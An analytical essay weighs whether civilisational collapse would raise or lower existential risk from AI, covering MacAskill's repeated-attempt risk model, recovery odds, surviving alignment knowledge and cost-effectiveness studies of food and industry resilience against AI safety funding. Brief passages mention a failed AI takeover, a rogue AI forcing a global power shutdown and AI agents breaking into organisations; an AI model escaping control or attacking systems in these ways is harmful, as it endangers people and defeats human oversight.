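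Rodriguez then put the odds of recovery between 97 and 99.99 percent. That range includes only the risk that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid, kills everyone before recovery. It omits the possibility that people survive but never industrialise, so it supports MacAskill less strongly than it seems to. Rodriguez warned that parts of the draft were probably substantially wrong, and by 2022 she thought permanent stagnation somewhat more likely than before. Her main worry was extreme climate change, which could make farming harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

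Research on population gives another reason for doubt. In the anthology *Essays on Longtermism*, Michael Geruso and Dean Spears argue that population growth like that of recent centuries isn't automatic, and that technological progress depends on population. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden also question the assumption that population would recover. In the simplest case, where population grows by a fixed percentage each year, a disaster that kills 99 percent of people leaves every later generation 99 percent smaller than it would have been. If birth rates are below replacement, the population shrinks further.

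Birth rates might not stay low, because people forced back into subsistence farming could have large families again, as farmers did for most of history. The population argument is more worrying for a partial collapse, in which people lose much of modern industry but keep having small families.

Nick Beckstead wrote in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015) that full recovery was significantly more likely than not, but he claimed no more confidence than that. He compared humanity to someone who doesn't know how saplings work, and so can't be confident that one will still become a great redwood after losing 40 percent of its branches. The world wars and the 1918 flu each killed at most about 5 percent of the world's people. The Black Death killed far more, but it came before the rapid progress that a modern catastrophe might interrupt. The lack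 of a close precedent is a good reason to distrust any figure as high as 99.99 percent, though it doesn't provide a better one.

### MacAskill's model of a second attempt

MacAskill has also modelled what recovery would mean for AI. He starts with the case where a "catastrophic setback" comes after people have safely built superintelligence. He defines such a setback as a disaster that returns civilisation to the technology of at least a century earlier. The survivors' descendants would then have to develop advanced AI and solve alignment again. He calls the added danger "Sisyphus risk", after the king in Greek myth who had to keep pushing the same boulder up a hill.

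Let *p* be the chance of an existential catastrophe during one attempt to get through this dangerous period, and *q* the chance of a catastrophic setback after a successful attempt. If only one setback can happen, the second attempt adds risk only when people survive the first, suffer the setback and then fail. The total is

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q* × *p*.

Toby Ord puts existential risk from all causes this century at about 17 percent. If *q* is 10 percent, the second attempt adds 0.83 × 0.10 × 0.17, or about 1.4 percentage points, for a total of 18.4 percent.

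Setbacks could also happen repeatedly. Let *E* be the chance that an existential catastrophe eventually happens. A setback returns people to the starting point, where they face *E* all over again, so

*E* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *q* × *E*,

and therefore

*E* = *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*) × *q*).

If *p* and *q* are both 10 percent, *E* is 0.10 / 0.91, or 10.99 percent. Allowing for any number of setbacks adds just under one percentage point to the risk of a single attempt.

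The formula also allows a comparison between making each attempt safer and making setbacks rarer. Here *q* starts at 10 percent throughout:

| Risk per attempt (*p*) | Eventual risk (*E*) | Points saved by cutting *p* by one point | Points saved by cutting *q* by one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.99% | 1.09 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 52.63% | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 90.91% | 0.92 | 0.09 |

When *p* is 10 percent, work on setbacks would have to gain about ten times as many points from the same resources to compete with work on *p*. When *p* is 50 percent, it would have to gain only 3.6 times as many. Setbacks matter most at intermediate values of *p* because people survive often enough to suffer one and the next attempt is still dangerous. At 90 percent, few civilisations get far enough to have a setback.

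However, percentage points may be the wrong unit of comparison. One commenter on MacAskill's model suggested comparing proportional cuts, since doubling a research budget might halve a risk whatever its size. If *p* is 50 percent and *q* is 10 percent, halving *p* lowers the eventual risk to 27.0 percent, while halving *q* lowers it only to 51.3 percent, so halving *p* reduces the risk by about 19 times as much.

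The model makes some familiar dangers look more important. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a nuclear war after superintelligence causes a setback, and the next attempt carries a 10 percent risk. This indirect route adds 0.5 percentage points to Ord's 0.1 percent estimate of the direct risk from nuclear war, which makes the total six times the direct risk. But this result depends on the 5 and 10 percent figures, which MacAskill chose for illustration.

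### Whether each attempt carries the same risk

In the calculations so far, each attempt carries the same, independent risk. Another commenter objected that alignment may instead be like a coin that has either two heads or two tails. Nobody knows which coin it is, but every toss will give the same result. If alignment is likewise either solvable or unsolvable, surviving the first attempt proves that it is solvable, and a second attempt adds no risk from that source.

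The risk could depend partly on chance in each attempt to build transformative AI and partly on how hard alignment is, which stays the same across attempts. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that alignment is easy, with a 1 percent risk of catastrophe per attempt, and a 10 percent chance that it is hard, with a 91 percent risk. The first attempt then carries an overall risk of 10 percent. If people survive it, alignment is probably easy, so the risk of a second attempt is only about 1.9 percent. With these invented figures, assuming that both attempts are equally risky overstates the danger of the second about fivefold.

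MacAskill accepted the objection but replied that it also weakens the case for alignment work today. If alignment will certainly succeed or certainly fail, more research can't change the outcome. He suggested that engineered pandemics depend more on chance than on an unknown fact, which would make them relatively more important.

Surviving once provides no reassurance if the second society is much less careful. MacAskill thinks today's world is on track to handle AI unusually well, though he calls that a low bar, and he expects a rebuilt society to be closer to average. If the first attempt carries a 5 percent risk and the second a 20 percent risk, a 10 percent chance of a setback adds nearly two percentage points to the total risk. But if today's competition between AI companies is unusually reckless, the same reasoning implies that an average society would be safer.

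### How fragile the world would be after superintelligence

The model also applies only if a world with aligned superintelligence can still collapse. MacAskill thinks this is possible because several rival countries might control such systems while AI makes biological weapons cheaper and wars faster. A failed AI takeover could also wreck power grids. He also imagines a slower route, in which frightened societies ban advanced AI, their birth rates keep falling, and over centuries they lose the ability to make advanced chips.

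A reply to the post questioned whether *q* could be as high as 10 percent. Robots don't catch diseases, and they need mines and energy but not farms. A few surviving AI systems could hold expert knowledge in almost every field, including how to repair the machines they run on. A plague that killed most of humanity might then set technology back very little. This objection is strong if robots are already common when the plague comes, but it is weaker for a war, in which power stations and data centres would be obvious targets.

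The answer also depends on what counts as a setback. One commenter argued that losing ten years of progress could be enough to make people repeat much of the dangerous period. Another agreed that a century isn't quite the right threshold, and suggested counting any disaster that destroys every aligned superintelligence. By that definition, a war that left most factories standing could count, while a far deadlier plague might not if one well-supplied data centre kept such a system running.

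MacAskill thinks that putting the leading AI under a single, broadly trusted coalition could make setbacks rarer, because fewer powers would be able to start a world war. Peter Salib replied that trying to achieve this could itself cause such a war. If one country seemed about to take control of the future, its nuclear-armed rivals would have reason to strike first, even if they expected its AI to be benevolent. They would probably strike before anyone had finished building superintelligence, a case MacAskill's formula doesn't cover.

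### A collapse before superintelligence

A collapse before people build transformative AI would delay their first attempt, but wouldn't add a second one. It would therefore change the total existential risk from AI only if it prevented recovery or made AI more or less dangerous when people finally built it.

Let *r* be the chance of recovery and *p*′ the risk that the rebuilt civilisation faces when it develops AI. Counting a failed recovery as an existential catastrophe, the risk after a collapse is

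(1 − *r*) + *r* × *p*′.

Suppose *r* is 97 percent, the bottom of Rodriguez's range. If today's risk is 10 percent, the delay would have to reduce it to about 7.2 percent to make up for the chance of never recovering. If today's risk is 50 percent, a reduction to 48.5 percent would be enough. If *r* were only 80 percent and today's risk were 10 percent, no improvement in AI safety would be enough.

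The more pessimistic people are about AI now, the less improvement they need to expect after a collapse to see it as a useful delay. Sören Mindermann made a similar point in a comment on GiveWell's article, that people who expect institutions to be unready for AI might even see a great disaster as the only path to a good outcome. The sums leave out the deaths of perhaps billions of people, which almost anyone would consider a decisive reason against such a disaster. They also don't show why the rebuilt society would use its extra time well.

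Beckstead doubted that the delay caused by a collapse would make AI safer. He thought much of the preparation for AI becomes easier as the technology gets closer, because researchers can see what they have to deal with, so he expected extra decades without computers to do little for alignment. He considered the quality of the people and institutions in charge more important, and expected a catastrophe to damage it. Mindermann replied that institutions might improve over the extra time. Beckstead answered that a catastrophe could slow social progress as much as technical progress, and that he was uneasy about "rocking the boat".

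His point about timing has grown stronger since 2015. Researchers can now study capable AI systems directly, and a collapse would take those systems away while leaving the basic problem unsolved. The coin argument also would not reassure survivors of an early collapse, because nobody would yet have shown that alignment can work.

### What would survive of alignment research

Most alignment research exists only on computers. MacAskill points out that the solid-state drives in ordinary laptops may start losing data after a few years without power. Hard disks keep their data longer, but their moving parts wear out. GitHub's Arctic Code Vault stores software on film that should last 500 to 1,000 years, though a society would need the right equipment to use it. Even if the files for an aligned AI survived intact, running it would require working chips and compatible software.

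Some of the knowledge isn't in files, such as what researchers learn from practice about which training methods work and how to interpret strange behaviour in a model. Very few people are alignment researchers, so a disaster that killed 99 percent of people would probably leave almost none of them, while plenty of farmers would survive.

Several commenters were more hopeful, arguing that people could keep copying a few gigabytes of research papers to new devices, at almost no cost, before the old ones failed. They also argued that a rebuilt society would have strong reasons to search the ruins, because anyone who knew which technologies had succeeded could make a fortune. Both arguments are stronger if recovery takes a century than if it takes thousands of years. Both also depend on someone keeping at least a few computers running, or later learning to read the old ones.

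How much alignment research survives a collapse matters mainly relative to how much AI research survives. One commenter thought the most important ideas behind AI algorithms would fit in a small book. If so, survivors might inherit instructions for building powerful AI without the experience needed to control it, which could be worse than losing both. But the same instructions would also let people build weaker systems early and use them for safety research. The commenter who raised this comparison was unsure which effect would be larger.

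Salib adds that people could rediscover alignment methods they had lost. Many current alignment methods, including those that use reinforcement learning (training by reward), closely resemble the methods that make AI capable. A society that relearned how to build advanced AI might therefore relearn much of how to align it. Salib cautions that nobody knows whether these methods will work on superintelligence. If they don't, rediscovering them would only bring people back to where alignment research stands today.

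MacAskill recommends printing the main findings on acid-free paper or microfilm and storing copies in several places. This would be much more useful once someone had solved alignment than it is now. For a collapse before then, the most useful document might be a plain account of what went wrong in 2026, since even readers who had never seen a computer could understand a description of AI agents breaking into real organisations.

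### Warnings, scarce resources and war

Such an account might not be enough to make people careful. Beckstead argued that societies learn narrow lessons from disasters. Campaigners often cite the 1918 flu when asking for better protection against pandemics, but it did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. MacAskill doubts that it even prepared the world for COVID-19. One commenter disagreed, saying that earlier pandemics had probably improved the response, including the very rapid development of vaccines.

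By this reasoning, the cause of the collapse matters. People who rebuilt after a failed AI takeover would know to fear AI, but survivors of a nuclear war might conclude only that nuclear weapons were dangerous. If the collapse came after superintelligence, historians would also learn that the earlier civilisation had built extremely capable machines, so governments could start preparing long before they had any of their own.

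A rebuilt society would also have fewer easily reached fossil fuels. The economist Robin Hanson thinks this would matter little, and that survivors who could communicate and share innovations would regain today's population and productivity within 20,000 years. Brian Tomasik, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), replies that there might still be some minimum below which growth becomes impossible, although he too leans towards expecting recovery. Scarcity could make AI safer, because slower growth would give institutions longer to notice problems, or more dangerous, because a country short of food and energy might take more risks to get a technology expected to provide both.

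Tomasik is more concerned about war. He judges outcomes by how far groups with different values can compromise and build AI cautiously together, instead of racing to build it first. His main historical example is nuclear weapons. The United States developed them during the Second World War and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and Pakistan began its programme after losing a war with India in 1971. In each case, conflict brought public money, a willingness to take risks and a hostility that made cooperation harder. Tomasik expects pandemics, financial crashes and other disasters to make war, and therefore a reckless AI race, more likely.

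This argument applies best to disasters that hurt the great powers without destroying them. A limited war between the United States and China could speed up work on AI within months. A collapse that ended chip production would stop the race, and the hostility would affect AI only if it lasted until people could make chips again. Tomasik also says in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay that his argument doesn't support recovery measures. He most wants direct work on compromise over AI, which he considers more useful than preventing other catastrophes.

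In 2015 he became less hopeful that preventing catastrophes is good under negative utilitarianism, the moral view that only reducing suffering counts, because he thought some disasters, such as a deliberately engineered disease, had a real chance of causing extinction, which would prevent future suffering. This change of mind depends on that moral view, which most people who worry about extinction don't share. It doesn't affect his evidence about war and weapons programmes.

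A commenter on the EA Forum argues that in a nuclear winter, countries would probably ban food exports and fight over what remained. If their governments knew in advance how to feed everyone by cooperating, they might keep trading, and the society that later built AI would be less hostile. Nobody has tested this, but it gives collapse planning a way to reduce *p* as well as save lives.

### Whether democracy would return in time

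In August 2025 MacAskill argued, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, that the world is more democratic than it would have been in most versions of history. A catastrophe could destroy existing democracies, and he expected the culture that followed to be less trusting, less cooperative and less open-minded. Ten years earlier, Beckstead had similarly argued that superintelligence would be much more likely to have the wrong values if less thoughtful scientists built it for an authoritarian government in a violent world.

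OscarD (2026), in *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, disputes this point by point. OscarD imagines that a country losing the race to superintelligence starts a war, which leads to a nuclear winter and leaves fewer than a billion people alive. The United States and Europe would be major targets, but so would Russia and China. Australia, New Zealand, southern South America and possibly South Africa are likely to suffer least, because their coasts keep them warmer and provide fish, and several of them normally export food. These regions are also unusually democratic.

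OscarD's analysis of which countries would be spared is specific to a northern nuclear war. A pandemic could spare a different set, and Beckstead's argument was partly about losing the few places where science is strongest. But OscarD shows that a catastrophe wouldn't necessarily destroy democracies first.

If democracy disappeared, it might reappear. OscarD had the AI model Claude list 74 major civilisations and score how democratic each was, then checked the doubtful cases by hand. Democracy seems to have arisen independently about four times: in ancient Greece, in ancient India, among the Iroquois of North America, and in Tlaxcala, in what is now Mexico. OscarD reasonably treats this as weak evidence, because the result depends heavily on what counts as a democracy. Still, if dozens of separate societies survived, a few would probably develop some democratic institutions.

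For AI, which society industrialises first matters more than how many societies are democracies. OscarD cites the argument in *Why Nations Fail*, by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, that inclusive political systems are better for long-run growth. Tomasik discusses the same theory but notes that China is technologically advanced without being a democracy. He suspects that technology is more certain to return than democracy, because military competition forces states to develop technology. *Why I’m less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand* similarly describes technical and economic recovery as fairly likely in many scenarios, but the return of today's morals and institutions as much harder to predict.

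Whether recovery would make AI safer or more dangerous may depend mainly on how quickly people rebuild. OscarD thinks Australians and New Zealanders would remember the value of democracy for tens or hundreds of years, but perhaps not for thousands. Rodriguez's best guess for recovery ranges from within living memory of someone's grandparents to 3,700 years, by which time an elected parliament might be as remote to people as the Bronze Age is to us. MacAskill has since conceded, in discussing his model, that the case for worse values after a collapse isn't very strong.

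In a reply to OscarD, the commenter Denkenberger raised the possibility that democracy could return too late, even if its eventual return were almost certain. A damaged world might be more vulnerable to a permanent global dictatorship. Or people might build advanced AI during a temporary period of worse values, and the AI could preserve those values when society would otherwise have abandoned them.

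## Whether a dollar reduces more risk in resilience or in AI safety

David Denkenberger, who raised that worry, works with ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a charity that plans how people could survive if farming or industry failed worldwide. With Anders Sandberg, Ross John Tieman and Joshua Pearce, he has published two studies that compare how much good a dollar does in such preparations and in AI safety. Most of their results favor resilience, sometimes by a factor of hundreds. But the studies depend on guesses about the far future, and they assume that the preparations will stay useful for about 20 years or more, which looks doubtful if transformative AI is close.

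Both studies estimate how much of humanity's long-run potential a dollar saves, counting losses from extinction, a failed recovery and lasting harm to people's values. "AI safety" here means preventing a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, AI that can do every human task at least as well as people. Nobody knows the true inputs, so a computer picks each one at random from a plausible range, calculates the result, and repeats this 32,000 times.

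Each study has two versions. One relies partly on a poll or survey, and Sandberg alone supplied the resilience inputs for the other.

### Living without industry

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, consider events that would knock out electricity and everything that runs on it, such as an extreme solar storm, a nuclear weapon set off high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics, a coordinated cyberattack, or a pandemic so severe that people stop going to work. They also mention that people might deliberately switch off the world's electricity to stop a rogue AI, a scenario much like Gruetzemacher's worst case, but they don't give this scenario its own probability.

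Their plan is cheap because it doesn't try to protect the electrical grid. Protecting the American grid alone against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons would cost roughly $20 billion. About $5 million would buy ten powerful shortwave radio stations and 4,000 receivers, enough to put 80 percent of the world's people within a day's walk of a receiver. The rest would pay for government plans to move people closer to food, and for tested instructions on things like treating water, building wood stoves and converting cars so that animals can pull them. The whole plan costs about $30 million in the first version and $50 million in Sandberg's.

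The first version uses a poll of the audience at a talk during a 2018 effective altruism conference. People chose from four ranges for how much of humanity's potential a global loss of industry would destroy. Half chose the top range, 10 to 100 percent, which the study counted as 30 percent. The average was 16 percent, compared with Sandberg's 7 percent. The poll also implied that the preparations would prevent 40 percent of the loss, while Sandberg expected 3 percent. The first version puts the yearly chance of such a disaster at 0.3 percent, and Sandberg puts it at 0.09 percent. Together, these three differences make the benefit about a hundred times larger in the first version.

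### Food without sunlight

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) focuses mainly on a nuclear war whose smoke blocks the sun for years while most factories keep working. The world stores enough food for about half a year. By one estimate, 90 percent of the people who survived the war itself would starve if the sun stayed blocked for five years. People could instead eat seaweed, mushrooms, sugar made from plant fibre, or bacteria that feed on natural gas. The paper proposes spending up to about $100 million on research, pilot projects and planning beforehand.

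The same preparations would help in smaller disasters that cut world harvests by about 10 percent, such as a war between India and Pakistan or bad weather on several continents at once. The average inputs are:

| | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of preparing | $80 million | $40 million |
| Years the preparations stay useful | 20 | 75 |
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
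| Long-run potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss prevented | 30% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of a 10% food shortfall | 3% | 0.9% |
| Long-run potential lost in a shortfall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of that loss prevented | 30% | 30% |

The two versions give nearly the same chance of nuclear war, but their estimates of how much a 10 percent shortfall would damage the far future differ more than 400-fold. Such shortfalls account for about as much of the benefit as nuclear war does in the survey version, but very little of it in Sandberg's.

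Sandberg's figures are easier to believe than the survey's. At the survey's rates, a century of wars and shortfalls would destroy nearly half of humanity's potential, yet the AI half of the same study puts total existential risk from all causes over the next hundred years at 16 percent. Lost potential and existential risk differ, since a disaster could make the future somewhat worse without ruining it, but the gap is still too large to ignore. Sandberg's inputs imply a loss of about 3.5 percent over the century, well within that 16 percent.

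### The results

Both studies assume that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of total spending buys the same improvement. The value of another dollar is therefore inversely proportional to the total already spent. Less than $100,000 had been spent on preparing for loss of industry and less than $1 million on resilient foods, so the next dollar for either looks far more valuable than the last dollar of its planned budget. The studies compare resilience spending with a dollar given to AI safety after that field has already received $3 billion.

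The table shows how many times as much good a dollar does in resilience as in AI safety, on average. The percentages are the share of random draws in which a dollar did more good in resilience.

| | Last planned dollar | Average dollar | Next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, poll version | 20 (88%) | 100 (95%) | 5,000 (over 99%) |
| Industry, Sandberg | 0.05 (50%) | 0.2 (76%) | 20 (99%) |
| Foods, survey version | 6 (84%) | 20 (92%) | 400 (98%) |
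| Foods, Sandberg | 3 (93%) | 10 (97%) | 100 (99%) |

In Sandberg's industry version, the last dollar for resilience does on average only a twentieth as much good as a dollar for AI safety, yet it does more good in half the draws. These figures can both be right because AI safety money is enormously valuable in a few draws. Suppose resilience scores 2 in every draw, while AI safety scores 1 in nine draws out of ten and 100 in the tenth. Resilience wins 90 percent of the time, but AI safety's average is 10.9. A donor who wants to do the most expected good should compare the averages. Denkenberger and his co-authors consider the percentages more robust, because a few extreme draws can change an average a lot.

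### The AI side of the calculation

The AI estimate in the foods study is simple enough to work by hand:

1. The average risk of an AI catastrophe is about 5.4 percent. This combines two methods, one giving about 4 percent with two-thirds of the weight and one giving 8 percent with the rest.
2. By the time dangerous AI arrives, about 500 researchers will be working on safety. Doubling their work would avert 3 percent of the bad outcomes.
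3. Each of the 500 extra researchers would therefore avert 0.054 × 0.03 / 500 of the total. The first of them does about 1.4 times as much as the average, because of logarithmic returns.
4. Hiring one researcher now eventually brings in others, for a total of 2.3.
5. A researcher costs $6 million over a career.

The result is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹² of humanity's future per dollar, so a billion dollars would save 0.17 percent of it.

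The same shortcut fails for foods. Multiplying the survey version's averages gives a benefit of nearly 4 percent of humanity's future for about $100 million. That is more than 200 times the AI figure per dollar, but the published ratio for the average dollar is 20. With Sandberg's inputs, the same method gives about 75, while the published ratio is 10. The published ratios can be right only if the average value of AI money is well above the range that contains 90 percent of the study's own AI draws.

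A few extreme draws could do that. For example, the number of researchers is drawn from a bell curve wide enough to include values near zero, and dividing the benefit among a handful of people makes each one look extraordinarily productive. That probably explains only part of the gap. But the error, if there is one, makes resilient foods look worse than their inputs imply, so it is more cautious to test the published ratios.

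The ratios are still sensitive to the AI inputs. If the risk from AI were 32 percent instead of 5.4 percent, the last dollar on foods would only tie with AI safety in the survey version, and 16 percent would be enough for a tie in Sandberg's. The 50 percent guess in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* would put AI safety ahead in both. But if 1,000 researchers shared the AI safety work instead of 500, each would contribute half as much, and the ratios would double in favour of foods. The studies' sensitivity checks changed only the resilience inputs, and three to seven of those had to be pessimistic at once before the next dollar did more good in AI safety.

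### Eight answers and three reviews

The survey behind the foods study went to 32 researchers who work on global catastrophes, and eight replied. Two of the eight had co-written the study, and four had ties to ALLFED, which could benefit if donors accepted the result. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that such respondents may overestimate both the damage from nuclear war and the value of preparing for it. They also warn that the wording of the questions presupposed that preparation would help. However, two of the study's four authors had also published on AI safety.

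The Unjournal, an organisation that publishes open evaluations of research, asked three people to review *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*. They gave it overall marks of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100.

Alex Bates, a specialist in cost-effectiveness, gave the lowest mark and thought it was premature to move money from AI safety to resilient foods on the basis of this paper alone. He pointed out that Sandberg's version is in effect a survey of one person, so its agreement with the other version is weak confirmation. He found it absurd on its face that $86 million could remove around 40 percent of the impact of a full-scale nuclear war, given that the study seems to assume that supply chains survive and that governments can smoothly put a new food into production. He also questioned the logarithmic returns. If the money pays for inventing a food, the first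 dollar may be worth nothing and almost all the value may come from the last one, in which case the ratios of 400 and 100 would no longer hold.

Anca Hanea, who studies decisions under uncertainty, gave the highest mark but asked whether the two halves of the model are independent. They aren't, as acknowledged in the study, since a nuclear war could delay AI and AI could change the chance of a nuclear war. Scott Janzwood, a political scientist and a friend of Sandberg's, was less troubled by the conflict of interest, because the people who know a subject well enough to analyse it usually have a stake in it. He wrote that, ideally, society would fund both fields properly.

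Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2023), in *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations*, conceded that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. They defended the logarithmic returns on the grounds that early research is cheap and raises the chance of success. They added that Sandberg had not seen the other version's inputs before choosing his own. They said they had compared foods with AI safety to show that foods deserve investment, and that they did not want donors to take the money from AI.

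The ratios are relevant to a donor with a fixed budget for existential risk, who has to choose between resilient foods and AI safety. But a government could pay for resilient foods out of its disaster budget without taking money from AI safety, and it would then need to know only whether the foods are worth their cost.

Outside estimates are less favourable to resilience. ALLFED's November 2025 fundraising appeal lists several. Marie Buhl, of the research group Rethink Priorities, made an extremely rough estimate that testing how fast people could scale up food production would cost $260 million for each hundredth of a percentage point of existential risk removed. The authors' response implies about $2 million for the same reduction. Nuño Sempere, who has evaluated several such charities, disagreed strongly with ALLFED's numbers but found the case for an organisation in this area relatively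 solid.

Buhl's figure is close to the one the foods study implies for AI safety, which is around $220 million per hundredth of a point at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale. A commenter on *Introducing Impact List* (2026), which presents a ranking of philanthropists by the good their donations do, had worked on the original calculations and likewise accepted that outside analyses put ALLFED closer to par with AI safety. This evidence makes rough parity easier to defend than a factor of 400.

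People who care mainly about those alive today may still prefer resilient foods. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that saving a life costs $0.20 to $400 through preparations for a 10 percent food shortfall, and $16 to $12,000 through AI safety. This comparison doesn't depend on how a shortfall would affect the far future, but it does assume that one happens while the preparations are still useful.

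### If transformative AI arrives soon

The foods study acknowledges that advanced AI would shorten the time its preparations stay useful, either by destroying humanity or by providing much better ways to survive a failed harvest. The survey version assumes they stay useful for 20 years on average. Sandberg's figure of 75 years is based on how slowly the world replaces its factories and machinery, which is a poor guide if AI starts redesigning them.

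Forecasts of when that might happen differ by more than a decade. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Nextgov/FCW reported that month in *"I was seriously wrong"* that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also published that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation.

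Panels give the longest timelines. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens this century. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) said 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before much of the year's progress. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. The later dates therefore deserve less weight than the earlier ones, but still some, because fast progress on tests may not carry over to every occupation.

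The ratios for foods are easy to adjust if the benefit of preparing is proportional to the years of use. The table uses a fixed average lifetime for each version.

| Years of use before AI ends the need | Survey: last dollar | Survey: next dollar | Sandberg: last dollar | Sandberg: next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (AI in 2028) | 0.6 | 40 | 0.08 | 2.7 |
| 4 (AI in 2030) | 1.2 | 80 | 0.16 | 5.3 |
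| 14 (AI in 2040) | 4.2 | 280 | 0.56 | 19 |
| 24 (AI in 2050) | 6 | 400 | 0.96 | 32 |

With four years left before transformative AI, the last dollar spent on resilient foods reduces slightly more risk than one spent on AI safety in the survey version, but far less in Sandberg's. In Sandberg's version, foods would still fall slightly behind even if transformative AI didn't arrive until 2050, because that version assumed benefits lasting well into the next century. The next dollar spent on foods stays ahead in every row, but only if the first small grants reduce as much risk as logarithmic returns imply.

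These figures overstate the benefit of work on foods because a plan that takes two years to develop would be useful for only two of the four years. They also understate it slightly, because both versions assume that the yearly chance of nuclear war falls as peaceful years go by, which makes the next few years more dangerous than the average year in the model. The race to build AI could make them more dangerous still, as ALLFED suggests. But for Sandberg's last dollar to match AI safety over four years, the chance of nuclear war would have to be about six times his average, or 3 percent a year.

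A short deadline also changes the estimate for AI safety. The $6 million pays for a 30-year career, so if dangerous AI arrives in four years and the cost falls in proportion, it drops to $0.8 million. The researcher would also have less time to attract others, so suppose the 2.3 in the calculation falls to 1. AI safety then becomes about three times as good per dollar, and the survey version's 1.2 falls to about 0.4. The true change may be smaller, because spending money well in a hurry is difficult and new researchers need training, but it still favours AI safety.

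Someone who is unsure about timelines should use the average number of useful years, not the most likely date, because a modest chance of a long wait preserves much of the value of preparing. Suppose AI is equally likely to end the need for resilient foods in two years or in 24. The average in Sandberg's version is then 13 useful years, and the last dollar's score is 0.52, compared with 0.08 for someone who firmly expects 2028.

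### When the preparations would outlast AI's arrival

An AI that outperformed every expert in 2028 wouldn't by itself feed people in a nuclear winter. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economy to take decades to absorb AI, and until it did, a failed harvest would be nearly as deadly as it is now. Rival countries could also keep their nuclear weapons after building superintelligence, which is one reason MacAskill worries about setbacks at that stage. In either case, the period counted in the table would continue after AI arrived.

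A ban of the kind Krueger wants would have a similar effect. If governments stopped the development of more powerful AI for 20 years, the preparations would stay useful for as long as they do in the survey version.

The shortwave radios and the instructions for treating water would also help people through the kind of emergency shutdown Gruetzemacher describes. Resilient foods would help less, because the sun would still shine and several of the foods need working factories. Neither study counts the benefits during such a shutdown, so the ratios for loss of industry may be too low for anyone who thinks one is plausible.

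Preparations that soon become obsolete could still do some permanent good, because a society that came through a famine in better shape might handle later AI better. The years in the table limit how likely the preparations are to be needed, but if they are used, their effects could last beyond those years.

### What each field receives

When it appeared, the foods study put spending on AI safety at about $10 million a year, with more than $1 billion already pledged. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* quotes a similar estimate from the Centre for Effective Altruism, about $9 million for 2017. Both figures are far out of date, but a reliable total for 2026 is hard to give, partly because so much of the work now happens inside AI companies. For a sense of scale, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) describes a fund with the equivalent of one full-time employee that has historically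 given away around $6 million a year in small grants.

Funding for resilience has fallen. According to ALLFED, since 2024 most funders of work on global catastrophes have moved the vast majority of their effort to AI safety, AI policy and biological risks that AI makes worse. ALLFED halved its team and its programmes in 2025. It said it needed about $400,000 more than it expected from major funders to keep its core staff and most important projects going for a year. The small-grants fund gives out 15 times that amount in a typical year.

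If total spending on resilient foods has grown from $1 million to $5 million since the study, the value of the next dollar has fallen fivefold under logarithmic returns, and Sandberg's ratio of 5.3, for AI in four years, drops to about 1. If AI safety spending has also grown, from the assumed $3 billion to $6 billion, the ratio doubles to about 2. The result could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. It is still a fairly good reason to fund a few cheap resilience projects, but a poor reason to move a large AI safety budget into resilience.

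The most useful early projects would replace some of the guesses with data. Neither version uses a trial of how crops grow in the conditions the study assumes. For $100,000, ALLFED could rent a growth chamber and spend a year raising plants in a simulated nuclear winter. A field trial would cost $200,000 to $600,000 and take one to two years. If the shortest AI forecasts are right, the results would arrive at about the same time as transformative AI.

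## Whether attention to collapse takes effort away from AI

Comparing a dollar for resilience with a dollar for AI safety matters most if the two compete. People who think they do often call collapse planning a distraction. They may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence:

- **Worry.** People who hear about one danger become less concerned about another. An experimenter could test this by telling a random half of a group about collapse and then asking everyone about AI.
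- **Staff and money.** An institution that takes up collapse planning moves people or funds out of AI work. Showing this takes budgets from before and after, and some reason to think the money would otherwise have gone to AI.
- **Carelessness.** People with a backup plan take more risks, which is moral hazard. The evidence would be developers or governments relaxing their precautions because the backup exists.

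Planning for collapse can take time away from AI without reducing concern about it. A minister might worry about AI as much as ever and still spend the week's only free afternoon on a blackout exercise.

### The same charge against extinction talk

Krueger thinks other work on resilience is pointless if AI kills everyone, but critics of people like him say talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. In 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated, though it didn't rule out a catastrophe. It wanted policymakers to concentrate on cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. *Artificial General Intelligence*,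 a 2025 article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, calls AGI an "illusion" that distracts digital governance.

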